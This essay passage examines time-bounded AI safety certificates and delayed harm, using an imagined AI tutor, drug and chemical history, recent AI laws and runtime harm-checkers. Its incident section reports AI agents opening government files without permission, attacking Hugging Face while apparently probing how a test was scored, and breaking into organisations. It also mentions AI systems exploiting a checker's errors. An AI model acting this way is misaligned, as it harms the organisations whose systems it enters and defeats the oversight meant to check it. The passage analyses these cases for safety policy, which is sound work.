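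OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Even a rare problem could therefore affect many people, but the estimate does not show whether the chatbot caused it. A better way to test causation would be to randomly offer some people a companion chatbot and follow everyone for several years, including those who stopped using it.

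*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues including Nora Ammann of Safeguarded AI, argues that humans could gradually lose control over institutions even if no AI system tries to seize power. This effect has not yet been measured. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does most of the work, that need weakens. An institution that replaces people with AI may outcompete one that doesn't, so others have to follow.

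The first step is plausible, and some governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes do seem less accountable to their citizens. But people would still have votes and property rights, and they could use AI to monitor officials. The main dispute is whether these protections would last. Sharma's study doesn't settle it, because it looked at individual users, not institutions. Researchers could start by tracking how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations over the years. A fall in that rate might only mean that the recommendations had improved, so researchers would also have to check some of the decisions independently.

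All three harms depend on how people respond to AI. Worden argues that a world model must therefore cover human society as well as physics. Otherwise, a safety certificate could be correct about every physical effect and still miss the three harms.

### How long do AI incidents go unnoticed?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. As with rofecoxib, the delay came from late recognition rather than latency, because the agent had already opened the files in June.

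OpenAI was quicker to recognise another incident. From 11 to 13 July, agents in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

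These delays of days to months are much shorter than the years it usually takes to find a drug's side effects. But a break-in is easier to recognise than a side effect, because the victim has its own records and a reason to check them. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, such as any in which an agent opened files without being noticed.

US agencies have since issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents during training and testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). In December six companies also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

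These measures should help catch agents that enter systems without permission, but they would not detect a doctor's declining skill, because she is using the AI as its developer intended.

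## What would a time-bounded AI safety certificate need to handle delayed harm?

A certificate would need a prediction horizon (the number of years ahead that someone has to look) long enough to include the harm, and somebody would have to keep studying the system's earliest users. The AI laws that the EU, California and Illinois have passed set dates for repeating a check, or rules for auditors, but none of them sets a prediction horizon.

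### What the law already requires

Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits a certificate to four years for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to five years for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Extending a certificate requires a new assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left these limits unchanged but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the products.

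Most systems on the list of sensitive uses will never have a certificate that could expire, because only biometric systems currently need an assessment by an outside body. The makers of a system that grades pupils or ranks job applicants, for example, assess it themselves.

Older systems also get an exemption. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. American law made a similar exception in 1976 for about 62,000 chemicals. The AI exemption will probably matter less because developers change their systems often, but it gives them a reason not to redesign old ones.

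California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors of AI risk, though developers do not have to hire one (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

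Illinois goes further and, from January 2028, will require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). They must also report their own assessments of catastrophic risk to the public when they release a model, and to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports to the state cover models that developers use internally (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)).

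| Rule | When the check recurs | Does it look ahead at consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| EU certificate | After four or five years at most | Yes, at foreseeable risks, over no set period |
| California's SB 813 | No set date, since assessments are voluntary | Yes, over no set period |
| California's AB 1405 | No set date | No, it regulates the auditors |
| Illinois audit | Every year | Mostly no, it checks compliance |
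| Illinois reports to the public | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, but only at catastrophic risks |
| Illinois reports to the state | About every three months | Yes, but only at catastrophic risks from internal use |

Limiting the law to catastrophic risks excludes most of the delayed harms that researchers have started to find in AI. Illinois generally follows California's earlier law on frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out gradual harms such as thousands of children slowly losing a skill.

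### An AI tutor with a one-year certificate

Suppose ten million pupils start using an AI tutor in the same year. Its certificate lasts one year and covers only harms that appear within a year. Without the tutor, 10% of pupils would fail a test of solving long problems unaided. After five years with it, 12% fail.

Every year, inspectors check the tutor's answers and the pupils' marks, find nothing wrong and renew the certificate. Each of the first four certificates is correct about the year it covers. By the end of the fifth year, 200,000 pupils lack a skill they would otherwise have had. The fifth check might also pass, because a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to a new curriculum. If every school uses the tutor, inspectors have no comparison group.

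To find the harm, researchers would need a group of pupils with the tutor and a group without it. The formula used earlier for drug trials gives the size of each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

They would have to follow both groups for the full five years. If the harm doesn't show before then, a one-year study would miss it, even with a million pupils.

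A real study would have to be larger. Schools usually adopt software for everyone, so researchers would compare whole schools, and pupils at the same school tend to get similar results. If the correlation between schoolmates is 0.05 and each school supplies 100 pupils, the required number of pupils is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. Each group then needs about 23,000 pupils from some 230 schools, which is still small compared with ten million, plus extra to allow for pupils who move away.

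A trial of a popular AI product could include more people than most drug trials could. If a quarter of the extra failures appeared by the second year, the failure rate would be 10.5% instead of 10%. Detecting that difference would take about 58,000 pupils in each group, even if researchers could assign the tutor pupil by pupil. A company with ten million users might be able to run a trial that large.

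### Terms for a better certificate

Thalidomide's tests on adults missed its harm to embryos, and CFCs' tests on guinea pigs missed their harm to ozone. A certificate could therefore list the groups of people and kinds of effect that nobody has checked. The tutor's certificate might state that the evidence covers pupils aged 11 to 16 over one school year, and doesn't cover younger children, unaided work or later effects. A primary school would then know that using the tutor with its pupils was an experiment. The list can include only gaps that somebody has thought of, and nobody in 1930 would have thought to list effects on the stratosphere. But the makers of CFCs could have stated that they had tested only for poisoning and fire, which might have led someone to ask what other effects the gas could have.

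The 1926 clearance of leaded petrol required no further evidence from the seller. An AI safety certificate could instead require the developer to submit new results at each renewal on the people who have used its product longest. At the tutor's third renewal, these would be three-year results for the first pupils, since another batch of one-year results would add almost nothing about late harm. The results should cover the tutor with all its updates, because that is what pupils experience. This evidence would still show no problem until the harm began to appear, as at the renewals of the imagined twenty-year drug.

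Who pays for the follow-up matters too. California's SB 813 lets auditors charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the company during an audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

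These rules make auditors less likely to slant a result. But a company that chooses and pays the researchers can also influence what they look for, which was a large part of the problem with Robert Kehoe's research on lead. A public body could collect a levy and choose the research questions itself. A levy on the tutor of 50p per pupil per year would raise £25 million over five years, or about £540 for each of the 46,000 pupils in the larger study. The regulator should collect the money from the start, because the 1926 committee left its follow-up to a later request to Congress. Independent researchers would also need a right to see the company's records, as Irving Selikoff found when an asbestos manufacturer refused him access.

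Capping the number of users gives up the most benefit of any of these terms. If only one million pupils could use the tutor for the first five years, it would harm 20,000 of them instead of 200,000. But suppose it also helped 5% of its users pass an exam they would otherwise fail. The cap would then prevent 180,000 pupils from losing a skill, but 450,000 others would fail an exam they could have passed. That is probably a bad trade even if the harm is certain, and at launch a regulator would only suspect it.

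A much smaller restriction than a cap would be enough to learn the answer. A lottery could pick 230 schools to go without the tutor for five years and serve as the comparison group. This wouldn't protect pupils at other schools during those years, but it would keep the harm from going unnoticed beyond then. It seems worth doing for almost any AI product that a whole school system is about to adopt.

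A certificate should also name the observations that would suspend it. The Ethyl company and DuPont promised to stop selling their products if someone showed they were harmful, but left unclear what evidence would count. The EU Act lets the certifying body suspend a certificate if a system stops meeting the Act's requirements, which doesn't help if the requirements don't cover the harm. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to Cooley. The tutor's harm would never trigger a report, because no incident takes place.

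The tutor's certificate could instead bar new pupils if its users' failure rate on the unaided test is at least one percentage point above the comparison group's and a second sample confirms the gap. The second sample guards against false alarms, because a regulator who tests twenty skills that the tutor doesn't affect should expect about one to show a difference by chance at the 5% significance level. Somebody must also have a duty to act, since NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings over Antarctica long before anyone examined them properly.

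Suspension does not help the 200,000 pupils who have already lost the skill. As with asbestos, the company could pay for committed harm from a fund it builds up while the product is still earning money. If extra lessons cost £500 per pupil, helping 200,000 pupils would cost £100 million, or £10 per user. But nobody could tell which pupils to help, because 1.2 million would fail the test and a million of them would have failed anyway. Lung cancer from asbestos raises the same difficulty. Lessons for all 1.2 million would cost £600 million. A requirement to set aside such sums would also favour large companies over small ones.

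The certificate shouldn't protect the developer from lawsuits after it expires. SB 813 handles this sensibly by making an audit relevant in court but not decisive. Its rule on records is less suitable for late harms. An auditor that removes trade secrets or other sensitive information from its annual report must keep the full version for only five years. The tutor's harm would come to light just as the auditor became free to destroy the full report, and a harm like that of DES would come to light about fifteen years after that.

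### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe in the real world?

These terms mostly limit a harm or help people notice it. Guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious because it aims to rule out harm in advance. Its defenders argue that a short horizon gives the verifier fewer possibilities to check, and that a monitor can disable the system if observations contradict the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

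Bridges show that theory can greatly improve safety. But everyone agreed on what a collapse was, and collapses came soon enough for engineers to learn from them.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the world. When engineers used formal methods to check landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, they showed that the software would do what its designers intended, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson thinks the AI dangers that people worry about most are far too complicated to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, but predicting what a new virus would do to people might require simulating whole human bodies for years. He also asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes.

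Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. He adds that physicists already understand the laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own workable models.

Dickson asks for too much detail. A model can leave out most of the world and still be safe to rely on if it errs towards caution. The EU's rules on very persistent chemicals work like this, since officials can restrict a substance without simulating its effects on cells. But Omohundro's reply covers only what engineers design, which would include an AI tutor but not its pupils.

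The two sides disagree less about short certificates than it seems, because Dickson accepts that researchers might get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. But this concession does little to help the defenders with delayed harm.

### A limit on harm while the system runs

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before an AI system takes it. The checker keeps a list of theories about how the world works. It gives each theory a plausibility, which it updates as data comes in, and uses each theory to estimate the probability that the action will cause harm. In the simpler version of the method, the checker multiplies each theory's plausibility by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the highest product. It treats that theory's probability of harm as an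 upper bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

This works because the true theory should eventually become the most plausible one. From then on, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. The bound is therefore at least as high as the true risk. But the proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that no two theories predict exactly the same observations.

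Delayed harm breaks the second assumption. Suppose the checker has two theories about the AI tutor.

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm to a pupil | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor does almost no harm | 99% | 0.1% | 0.00099 |
| The tutor lowers a skill after five years | 1% | 2% | 0.0002 |

The checker picks the first theory and reports a bound of 0.1%. If the second theory is true, the risk is twenty times higher. If the harm appeared within a month, results from a thousand pupils would correct the mistake. But both theories predict the same results for the first four years, so their plausibilities stay at 99% and 1% during that time, however many pupils use the tutor.

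A more cautious checker could consider every theory with a plausibility of at least 1%. It would then report 2%, but it would also block many harmless actions. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists overcaution among the unsolved problems, along with the danger that an AI system will learn to exploit the checker's errors.

The bound also depends on what counts as harm. In the method, harm is a yes-or-no variable, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing data about it to future work. In one of their examples, the checker assesses harm from the state of the world immediately after the action. If harm from a refrigerant had meant only poisoning or fire, a perfect checker would have approved CFCs in 1930. A wider definition for DES, such as "any serious illness in the patient's children", would have been easy to write, but nobody in the 1940s had the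 data to estimate the chance of that harm.

Bengio notes that more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the ideal answer without an endless supply of data. This is attractive because most worries about AI grow as computers improve. But the ideal answer is only the best one the existing data allows, so in the tutor's fourth year it would still be 99% and 1%.

### Which side do CFCs and DES help?

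Molina and Rowland used a model to predict a harm from CFCs that no safety test had found, which supports Dalrymple and colleagues' view that testing isn't enough. But later models failed to predict the ozone hole. Although the models were good enough to justify restricting CFCs, they were much too poor to certify that any given amount was safe.

DES is better evidence for the critics. Nobody in the 1940s could have predicted from the molecule that it would cause cancer in the patients' daughters twenty years later. A run-time monitor would have recorded apparently healthy girls for two decades, and nothing in that record would have contradicted the world model. Dieckmann's trial gave doctors a good reason to stop prescribing DES, and it didn't require a world model.

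Neither case is evidence against using short certificates for harms that happen quickly. If a drone can only hurt people by hitting them, a continually renewed proof that covers its next minute of flight addresses nearly all the harm it could cause.
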